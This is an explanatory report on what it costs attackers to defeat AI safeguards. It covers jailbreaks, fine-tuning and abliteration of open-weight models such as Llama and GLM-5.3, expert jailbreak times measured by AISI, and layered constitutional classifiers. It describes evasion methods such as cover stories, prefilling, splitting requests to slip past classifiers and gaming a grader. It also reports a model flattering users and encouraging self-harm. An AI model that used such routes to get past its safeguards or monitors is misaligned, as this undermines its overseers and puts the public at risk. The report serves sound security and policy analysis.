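# What it costs an attacker to defeat the safeguards of hosted and open-weight AI models

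## What is being attacked, and what counts as a cost?

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer detailed questions about chemistry, biology and computer security. Some of those answers would help a person who wanted to build a weapon or break into a network, so developers add *safeguards*, meaning any measures in or around the model that are meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find ways round these safeguards. The cost to an attacker of doing so depends a great deal on how the developer released the model.

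A *hosted model*, such as Claude, runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface (API). An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, are open-weight models.

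A developer that hosts a model can later publish its weights, but it cannot undo the publication. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, gives Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a gradual release. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations.

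### Which safeguards survive a download

*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so downloaded copies of the model have them too. A *safeguard classifier* is a separate system that screens a hosted model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful exchanges. The provider of a hosted model can also monitor use, check who its customers are, ban accounts, and change or withdraw the model.

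| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Part of the model; users cannot reach the weights | Part of the file; the holder can train or edit it away |
| Filtering of the training data | Keeps some hazardous knowledge out of the model | Still holds, unless the user supplies the missing knowledge |
| Safeguard classifiers | The provider runs them on users' exchanges | The holder can leave them out |
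| Monitoring of use | The provider can look for patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Identity checks and account bans | The provider decides who gets in | There is no account to ban |
| Updates and withdrawal | The provider changes the version that it serves | The holder can keep the old file |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes the same distinction in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access to the model. Refusal training still affects a model after its weights are released, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily.

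Some developers publish a classifier alongside their weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters as valuable but trivial for anyone who holds the weights to disable. Tse and colleagues agree, and add that the filters still prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers. A business that downloads a model for customer service, for example, has good reason to leave the filter on.

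The attacks available depend on which kind of access the attacker has. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks can work on both hosted and open-weight models, and the attacker only needs to be able to send messages. An attacker who has the weights can also use fine-tuning or abliteration. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, and it can undo refusal training. *Abliteration* is editing a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, without ordinary fine-tuning.

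*Tamper resistance* is the amount of such modification a safeguard can withstand before the harmful behaviour returns. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work difficult enough. Some providers also let customers fine-tune hosted models through the API, so the two forms of release are less distinct than they appear in the table.

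### Repair

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to prevent people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

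The same holds for a safeguard with a known flaw. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but the correction reaches only users who choose to install it, and an attacker will not install it.

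The provider of a hosted model has to learn of a problem before it can repair it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable channel for telling them. An attacker who keeps a working jailbreak private may go on using it for some time.

### Four currencies

An attack takes money, computing, expertise and time. Attackers spend money on API calls, accounts and rented machines. Computing is usually measured in *GPU-hours*. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one AI processor, and it can be converted into dollars at the current rental price. The expertise needed ranges from knowing how to download a file to the skills of a professional machine-learning team. Time includes both hours of work and calendar days, since ten hours of work may take weeks if the provider keeps closing the attacker's accounts.

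Tse and colleagues sort attackers by expertise and resources together:

- Ordinary users do not modify weights. They rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public software.
- Professional teams have the engineering capacity for full fine-tuning and for building larger systems around a model.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing comparable to those of a model developer.

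An attacker's tier does not determine what the attacker can get, because a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. This is a count of search results, and many of the models may be small or poor, but it shows that plenty of people have removed safeguards from models and shared the results for free.

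This is the difference between fixed and marginal cost. The *fixed cost* is what somebody pays once to find or build an attack, and the *marginal cost* is what the attacker pays each time the attack is used. If the fixed cost is F, the marginal cost is m and the attacker gets n harmful answers, the average cost of an answer is

F/n + m.

If an open-weight model's safeguards have already been removed, someone else may have incurred F. The user still has to run the model, which takes substantial computing and skill for the largest models. With a hosted model, the provider supplies the computing and charges for it in m, while F is the cost of finding a jailbreak that works. If the provider fixes the jailbreak, that limits n, and the attacker has to incur some or all of F again.

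A small F matters only if someone wants to remove the safeguards, and most people who download an open-weight model will never do so. Bengio and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

### What counts as success

The cost of an attack means little unless it is clear what the attack achieved. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the attack gets the model to answer. This rate depends heavily on who judges whether a request has been answered.

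Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests for each model, and judged the results in several ways. The loosest test counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. By that test, one class of attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). By a stricter test, in which another language model scored how specific and convincing each response was, the same class of attack succeeded in 4 of 150 (2.7%). The researchers also read the final responses from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 merely restated the request.

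The price per success is 36 times higher if the same bill is divided by 4 successes instead of 144. The stricter count of 4 is also uncertain, because the researchers had no independent human labels to check the scoring model against, but it at least measures something an attacker would pay for.

The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

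1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. AISI saw a mild case of this when it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model occasionally refused a cyber task, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

The formula does not fit an *adaptive attack*, in which the attacker adjusts each new attempt according to how the target responded to the last one, so the chance of success changes as the attack goes on. A study that leaves out adaptive attacks may overstate the cost to a determined attacker. FAR.AI, a research organisation, left them out of its 2026 comparison of hosted models, as its chief executive, Adam Gleave, acknowledged in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

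The price depends on the criterion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt costs ten cents and one attempt in 100 gets a harmful question answered.

| What the attacker wants | Average attempts | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful answer | 100 | $10 |
| Answers to eight of the ten questions in a domain | 800 | $80 |
| The same eight, each as good as the model's normal work, if one answer in four is that good | 3,200 | $320 |

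The last row accounts for *capability loss*, also known as the jailbreak tax, which is how much an attack lowers the quality of a model's answers. A response can contain no refusal and still be too vague or too wrong to use. Studies that check only for refusals do not measure this loss.

To cover a whole domain, a serious attacker would look for a *universal jailbreak*, a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in that domain, rather than rely on brute repetition. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges that a harmful project would need. Finding one may be expensive, but each further answer then costs little more than an ordinary query.

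Studies and bounty programmes each set their own threshold for "universal". OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would get all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions answered. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that would get all five of its questions answered without triggering moderation. An attacker who needs only seven answers out of ten has an easier task than the one the first programme set, and probably a cheaper one.

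### How computer security rates effort

Security engineers had to compare different kinds of cost long before language models existed. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, has evaluators rate an attack by its *attack potential*, the effort needed to create it and carry it out. They score five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
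|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Known to only a few individuals: 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access) | Unlimited, with no risk of detection: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-built equipment: 9 |

A total of up to 9 points is rated "Basic", 10 to 13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High", and above 24 "Beyond High". The standard states that these values are not mathematically proven and that evaluators may need to adjust them for a given technology. It also states that one factor can substitute for another, as when better equipment saves time. Little expertise is needed, it adds, once somebody has made an easy tool and distributed it freely, a description that fits abliterated models on a public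 website well.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, currently uses the method for chip cards, as set out in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). Smartcard evaluators also score identifying an attack separately from exploiting it, which is close to the split between fixed and marginal cost. In a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, less than a day's work scores 1 point if spent finding the attack and 3 points if spent using it. Weighting use more heavily makes sense because an attack that takes a long time on every use does not spread far.

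This scale wasn't designed for language models, but it shows what a price in dollars can leave out. Suppose an expert spends three weeks on an attack, using public information and ordinary equipment, and needs less than a day of access to the target. The attack scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise and 1 for access, for a total of 11, which rates as Enhanced-Basic. Now suppose the same attack uses up a hundred samples of the target. On a hosted model, the nearest equivalent would be a hundred banned accounts, which might cost very little. The access score still rises to 10, which brings the total to 20 and the rating to High.

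Access scores zero when someone attacks a downloaded model on a private machine, because no provider can notice the attempts and the attacker can take as long as the work requires. A dollar price can include the rent on the machine and the expert's hours at an assumed wage, but there is no obvious way to include the risk that a hosted provider will notice the attack and report the attacker.

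## What does it cost to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model?

Anyone who has a model's weights and wants the model to stop refusing requests can alter the weights or download a copy that someone else has altered. Researchers have reported the cost of altering a model's weights several times since 2023. The computing costs they reported range from nothing to $4,400, and the most recent figure is the highest.

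### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta invested heavily in safety training before it released Llama 2-Chat in 2023. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid that training with one GPU and a budget of less than $200. They fine-tuned the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions, as well as Mistral's Mixtral model. Afterward, the largest Llama refused about 1% of the requests on two refusal benchmarks and retained its performance on two benchmarks of general ability.

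The $200 is a budget ceiling, so it doesn't give a price for any one model. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, came closer to one by timing the removal of safeguards from Llama 3, Meta's next generation. Industry-standard fine-tuning methods took five minutes on one GPU for the 8-billion-parameter version and cost under $0.50. The 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50. Newer methods cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. Volkov also altered the smaller model in half an hour on a free cloud service.

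According to Volkov, removing a model's safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The time fell because the methods improved, even though the models attacked were no smaller. An earlier study in the same series took tens of hours on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and a year later Volkov needed less than one hour for a model five times that size. He expected a further two- to tenfold reduction in 2025.

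These prices cover only GPU time. Fine-tuning also needs training examples, and Volkov already had two private collections from the earlier studies, with about 5,000 and about 18,000 question-and-answer pairs. An attacker starting from scratch would have to find or produce similar data. Abliteration avoids most of that expense because it involves no training.

The quality of the harmful answers is also uncertain. Volkov's altered models answered harmful requests about as often as models under the best known jailbreaks, and their scores on multiple-choice exams fell very little. But he points out that the attack success rate counts attempts to reply, so a model could score well while producing gibberish. He read the answers and thought they looked reasonably good, but left a systematic comparison for later work. The exam scores make it unlikely that the alteration badly damaged the models,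 but they don't test whether a model's instructions for something harmful would work.

### GLM-5.3

Llama 2 and Llama 3 are weak models by the standards of 2026, so a malicious user would gain little from them. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, would be more useful to an attacker. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find software vulnerabilities. It is also far larger than the Llama models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Tom's Hardware puts at about 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active for each piece of text it processes.

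In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the model's capabilities and safeguards. They conclude that attackers can get past the safeguards with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time. The 100% figure came from abliteration, which the team carried out itself.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards in the study took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. The model had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%, and its performance on science questions had not dropped. In a footnote, Anthropic estimates that a team with previous experience would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,200.

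Both dollar figures assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour and exclude wages. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives a price of $3.79 an hour for an Nvidia H200, a processor suited to a model of this size. At that rate, the 2,200 hours would cost about $8,300 and the 600 hours about $2,300. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, one week of an engineer's work would add $4,000.

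The figure of 600 GPU-hours is an untested estimate. If it is about right, Anthropic spent nearly three-quarters of its 2,200 GPU-hours working out the method, and a team would not have to repeat that work on a similar model. On a machine with eight GPUs, 2,200 GPU-hours takes eleven and a half days of continuous use, and 600 takes a little over three. The shorter time is consistent with outside developers posting altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

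Accounts of the study disagree about which model the 2,200 GPU-hours were spent on. Vonk reports that figure for GLM-5.3, while Tom's Hardware reports it for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version. If Tom's Hardware is right, the full model may well have taken more. However, Tom's Hardware may have mixed up the two models. It reports that the full model's weights need 306 gigabytes of memory in a format that uses one byte per parameter. The full model has 744 billion parameters, so it would need about 744 gigabytes.

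The refusal rates are easier to reconcile. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports rates of about 3% and 2% on two of Anthropic's three sets of harmful requests. Averaging these with Vonk's upper figure of 12% for the third set gives about 6%, the single figure that Tom's Hardware gives for the full model. The remaining refusals would not hinder an attacker much, since the attacker can reword a refused request and send it again on a private machine.

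Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to hosted models and doesn't release their weights, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company is considering a stock market listing. Vonk adds that the study ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. These are good reasons to treat the study's language with care. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", but Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks to finish its safety evaluation and hardening. Tom's Hardware also reports that the unaltered model refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models do.

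The removal cost looks more reliable. Outside developers also removed the refusals, so the result does not rest only on Anthropic's report, and anyone with a few thousand dollars can repeat the work and check the cost. Anthropic also put the $1,200 figure in a footnote, which suggests it was not trying to make removal look as cheap as possible.

### Three routes and the access they need

Abliteration was the most expensive of the three attacks that Anthropic compared. The team ran each variant 50 times in a simulated setting where the model was asked to take part in a cyberattack. Vonk sets out the results by what the attacker has to control:

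| Route | Access needed | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude through its API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive cover story | Sending messages | 64% | Refused |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the model's reasoning for it) | Control over the model's output | 92% | The API does not allow it |
| Abliteration | The weights | 100% | The weights are not available |

The cover story required no computing beyond the query. If each attempt is independent and has a 64% chance of working, three attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who wants help with a single task may therefore have no reason to spend thousands of dollars altering the weights. Altering them makes more sense for a long project that involves hundreds of requests to the model, where any refusal interrupts the work.

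The percentages are approximate, since 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Each rate also describes only one simulated scenario, and a different task might produce more or fewer refusals.

Fasano and colleagues report that none of the attacks succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Only the cover story tested Claude's safeguards, and one simple deception is a weak test of how they would hold up against an expert who kept trying. The other two attacks failed because Anthropic does not give its customers the access those attacks require. This is a real advantage of hosting, since it blocks the two most effective attacks whatever the model has learned to refuse.

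### Why resistance to prompts says little about the removal cost

An open-weight model trained to resist jailbreaks can still be cheap to alter. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how well GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, resists jailbreaks, but not what it costs to alter. Evaluators downloaded the weights, ran the model on their own servers and sent it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without that jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

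GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the US models that CAISI tested, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI rated it moderately robust to public jailbreaks in both domains.

These results cover attackers who do not modify the model. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it states that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards hold up against prompts. It therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

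A simple formula shows why. Let P be the cost of getting a harmful answer by prompting, and R the cost of getting it by altering the weights. The user of a hosted model has to pay P. Someone who holds the weights can choose the cheaper route, and pays

min(P, R).

Suppose better refusal training raises P from $100 to $100,000 while R stays at $1,200 (the figures for P are invented). The cost of attacking the hosted version rises a thousandfold. For an attacker who holds the weights and can alter them, the cost rises only from $100 to $1,200, and raising P above $1,200 has no further effect. If a free altered copy is already available, R is close to zero, and raising P at all makes very little difference to this attacker.

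P can also be close to zero. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. The model worked as an agent, using tools over as many as 300 turns, and never refused. This result appears to differ from that of the 30 malicious requests because the exploit tasks had no stated harmful purpose. An attacker who presents the work as ordinary security research may not need to defeat any safeguard.

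Resistance to malicious prompts is still useful in an open-weight model. It deters people who would not bother to alter the weights or look for an altered copy. It also protects honest users from *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the user's AI agent will read. This attacker cannot alter the weights, because the victim runs the model. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2.

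### Automated tools and shared copies

Specialists carried out the Llama and GLM-5.3 studies, but free software now automates the removal of safeguards from many models, and non-specialists can use it. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, first published in the Financial Times (FT) in 2026, describes tests by FT journalists and the AI safety group Alice. The FT used one such tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about biological weapons that the original had refused.

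Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removing safety features might once have taken a more informed and persistent person but is now much easier for the average person. The test supports his claim about the skill required. It is weaker evidence of how well the removal worked, because the article includes examples of harmful answers but no refusal rate, and no information on whether the altered model lost any ability.

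The tool's creator told the FT that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Both totals are his own, and one person or automated system can download the same file many times. A few popular models may account for most of the downloads. Even if the number of users is a small fraction of 13 million, it is far larger than the number of people who could have removed the safeguards themselves in 2023.

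If the person who removes a model's safeguards shares the altered file, later users don't have to pay to remove them again. Split among 3,700 people, Anthropic's $4,400 bill for GLM-5.3 would come to about $1.20 each, but the publisher normally gives the file away. Tom's Hardware notes that developers make altered models mainly for simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, but an attacker can download the same file and use it against a real network.

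The shared file can also be very small. Volkov found that the changes to a Llama 3 model fit into an add-on of less than 100 megabytes, which other users can attach to their own copies to remove the safeguards immediately. The full weights of the 70-billion-parameter version take up about 140 gigabytes in the usual format. The add-on is easy to host and send privately, so taking down the large files would not be enough to stop it from spreading.

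Free copies of a model with its safeguards removed can appear soon after its release. According to Volkov, a high-quality altered version of Llama 3 70B appeared 20 days after the model's release in 2024. An altered version of GLM-5.3, a model ten times larger, appeared within days. The creator of the automated tool says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These cases involve different models and quality standards, so they don't establish a trend, but none of them left the developer much time to respond.

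The likely response is also unclear. Google told the FT that abliteration is a known technical challenge for all open models, and that it evaluates its models for safety before launch. GitHub, which hosts the removal tool, prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code is useful for education and security research. Neither company described a way to withdraw an altered model once people have copied it.

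The next user still faces some obstacles. Altered copies vary in quality, and a person with little expertise may find it hard to tell a good one from one that answers every question badly. Running GLM-5.3 also takes data-centre hardware. Removing the refusals also does not restore dangerous material that a developer left out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models.

### What became cheaper and what became dearer

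The skill column below uses the attacker tiers from Concordia AI's framework, and assigning each study to a tier is a matter of judgement.

| Source | Model and size | Method | GPU time | Computing cost | Skill | Refusals after removal | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | Fine-tuning | One GPU | Budget under $200 | Skilled developer | About 1% | Yes, on two general benchmarks |
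| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | Fine-tuning | 5 minutes; 1 minute with newer methods | Under $0.50 | Skilled developer | Answers about as often as under the best jailbreaks | Little loss on multiple-choice exams |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | Fine-tuning | 45 minutes; 30 minutes with newer methods | Under $2.50 | Skilled developer | As above | As above |
| The Irish Times, 2026 | Llama 3.3, size not given | Automated tool | Under 10 minutes, no specialist hardware | Little or nothing | Ordinary user | No rate given | Not reported |
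| Vonk on Anthropic's study, 2026 | GLM-5.3, about 744 billion | Abliteration | 2,200 hours; estimated 600 for a practised team | $4,400; estimated $1,200 | Professional team | 2–12%, down from over 90% | No drop on science questions |

Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model that one GPU can handle used to take tens of hours or more, and now takes minutes. The skill required has also fallen, from knowing how to fine-tune a model to knowing how to run a free program. Downloading a copy that someone else has already altered takes even less skill.

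Removing the safeguards from the largest open-weight models now takes more computing. Volkov's fastest method took half a GPU-hour on Llama 3 70B. Anthropic used 4,400 times as many GPU-hours on GLM-5.3, and even the estimate for a practised team is 1,200 times as many. Size alone cannot account for the increase. GLM-5.3 has about eleven times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, so if the work grew in proportion to size, it would take a little over five GPU-hours.

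Some of the remaining gap probably comes from what each study counted. Volkov counted only the time the removal took once he had methods that worked. Anthropic's total seems to include a lot of trial and error, judging by its much lower estimate for a team that had done the work before. A very large model also needs several GPUs at once, so an hour spent loading it or checking its answers on an eight-GPU machine counts as eight GPU-hours. The table doesn't show that removal became a thousand times harder between 2024 and 2026.

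If most of the cost comes from experimentation, it should fall as people publish their methods, as it did for the Llama models. If most of it comes from the memory and processing that a very large model needs, cheaper methods will help less, and the next generation of larger models could raise the cost again. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 2,200 hours that would show which is the case. Developers are also working on safeguards that survive changes to the weights, which would make removal more expensive.

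The capabilities an attacker gets by removing a model's safeguards have changed more than the price of removing them. CAISI estimated in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best US models on cyber tasks. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected defenders. A few thousand dollars is a serious expense for a hobbyist but a minor one for a criminal group. Once one of them has paid it and published the modified model, everyone else can download it.

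## How much expert time does it take to jailbreak a hosted model?

An attacker has to find an input that gets past every safeguard the provider runs, because they cannot edit the refusals out of a hosted model. Most of the cost is the time a person spends looking for that input. AISI, the UK government's testing body, has published some of the few figures on that time. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, which took minutes for some systems and most of a working day for others.

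### AISI's timings

The testers are specialists whose job is to find jailbreaks. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a republished New York Times article, describes four of them getting a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused their direct questions, so they used their own software to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. The team works with the companies and reports the weaknesses it finds, so its members presumably do not have to hide from the provider or replace banned accounts, as a criminal would.

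AISI timed how long its testers took to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The earlier system took ten minutes and the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Testers succeeded once they had a single attack that got the model to comply with a high proportion of the biological requests its developer had trained it to refuse. AISI warns that compliance may not indicate danger, since the answers could be inaccurate or a novice might not be able to use them. It also expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

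The two times measure different kinds of work. On the earlier system, the testers used an attack that was already public, so the ten minutes are roughly the time it takes to apply a known attack and leave out the time its inventor spent. On the later system, the seven hours include developing a new attack, which wouldn't have to be repeated for each use. The time needed to invent an attack may therefore have risen by much less than 40 times. AISI doesn't name the systems or say whether the same company made both, so some of the increase may reflect a difference between companies.

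At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, ten minutes of expert time costs about $17 and seven hours costs $700. Both are less than the $4,400 of computing that Anthropic used to remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3. However, very few people can do what AISI's testers do, and they could probably charge much more than $100 an hour. The provider can also fix the jailbreak.

### Differences between providers and requests

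Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team, gave further times in his talk on the state of jailbreaks. He called time a rough metric, and the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

| What AISI's team attacked | Less expert time | More expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different providers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
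| One model, two kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The same model can thus be about 30 times harder to jailbreak for one purpose than for another. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of requests. This narrow focus also explains why people post successful jailbreaks online soon after a company describes a model as robust. Protection can vary even within a single category of misuse, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

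More capable models are not much harder to attack. AISI and the security company Gray Swan compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well the models withstood attacks in a public competition. The test scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

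A provider can add safeguards to a hosted model that take hours to defeat, but hosting alone does not make an attack take that long. AISI reports very short attack times for open-weight models, and similar times for hosted models from less careful providers and for less protected kinds of request. Some providers have added the stronger safeguards only for biology.

According to The Indian Express, Davies's team took about six hours in 2026 to get hacking tips from what was then the newest version of ChatGPT, close to the time biological requests had taken a year or so earlier. This is one result on one product, but it suggests that OpenAI has extended its stronger safeguards to computer security.

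### How layers of classifiers add work

AISI names safeguard classifiers as one reason that biological jailbreaks became harder to find. Anthropic's version, *Constitutional Classifiers*, is named after a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses the list to generate thousands of example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these. The company can change the list and retrain the classifiers to cover a new kind of attack.

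In the original design, an attacker who wants a harmful answer has to get through several stages with the same prompt:

1. An input classifier scores the prompt before the model answers. It blocks openly harmful requests, so the attacker has to disguise the request.
2. The model has to understand the disguised request and answer it despite its refusal training.
3. An output classifier scores the answer as the model produces it, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. The attacker therefore needs the model to disguise the answer too, in a form that the attacker can decode.
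4. The provider can look through the records afterwards, ban the account and fix the weakness.

A prompt that gets through one stage may fail at the next. Disguising a request more heavily helps it get past the classifiers, but also makes it harder for the model to interpret and tends to lower the quality of the answer.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sent a random sample of attack prompts written by human testers to versions of a model with different safeguards. With refusal training alone, about 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. If an attacker sent such prompts at random, the average number of attempts per success would rise from 7 to 50 and then to 200. Each failed attempt also gives the provider another chance to notice the account.

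In the original design, the output classifier scored the model's answer without the request, a weakness that skilled attackers could exploit. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model answer in substitute words that looked innocent on their own. The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer together with the request.

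This was more robust but cost about 50% more to run, so they added a cheaper first check called a *linear probe*. As the model writes, the probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model and turns it into a score for how harmful the conversation looks. The model has already computed these numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier, which makes the final decision with a combined score:

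0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes, so an attacker has to find a prompt that both miss.

### The first tests, 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced testers and newcomers. About 183 took an active part. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

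The testers sent in 113 reports. Nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, but none contained answers to all ten at that level. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but it relied on a programming error that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it.

Testers achieved many of the partial successes by exploiting the grading. A language model compared each answer with a checklist of expected details, so testers could score points by getting very long answers or by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than their scores implied.

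Their best tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, but a harmful project takes many steps. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting all ten would be

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot retry a step or find the missing information elsewhere, so the true chance would be higher.

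The prototype was too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A revised version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In Anthropic's tests, 86% of automated jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model without classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with the revised ones.

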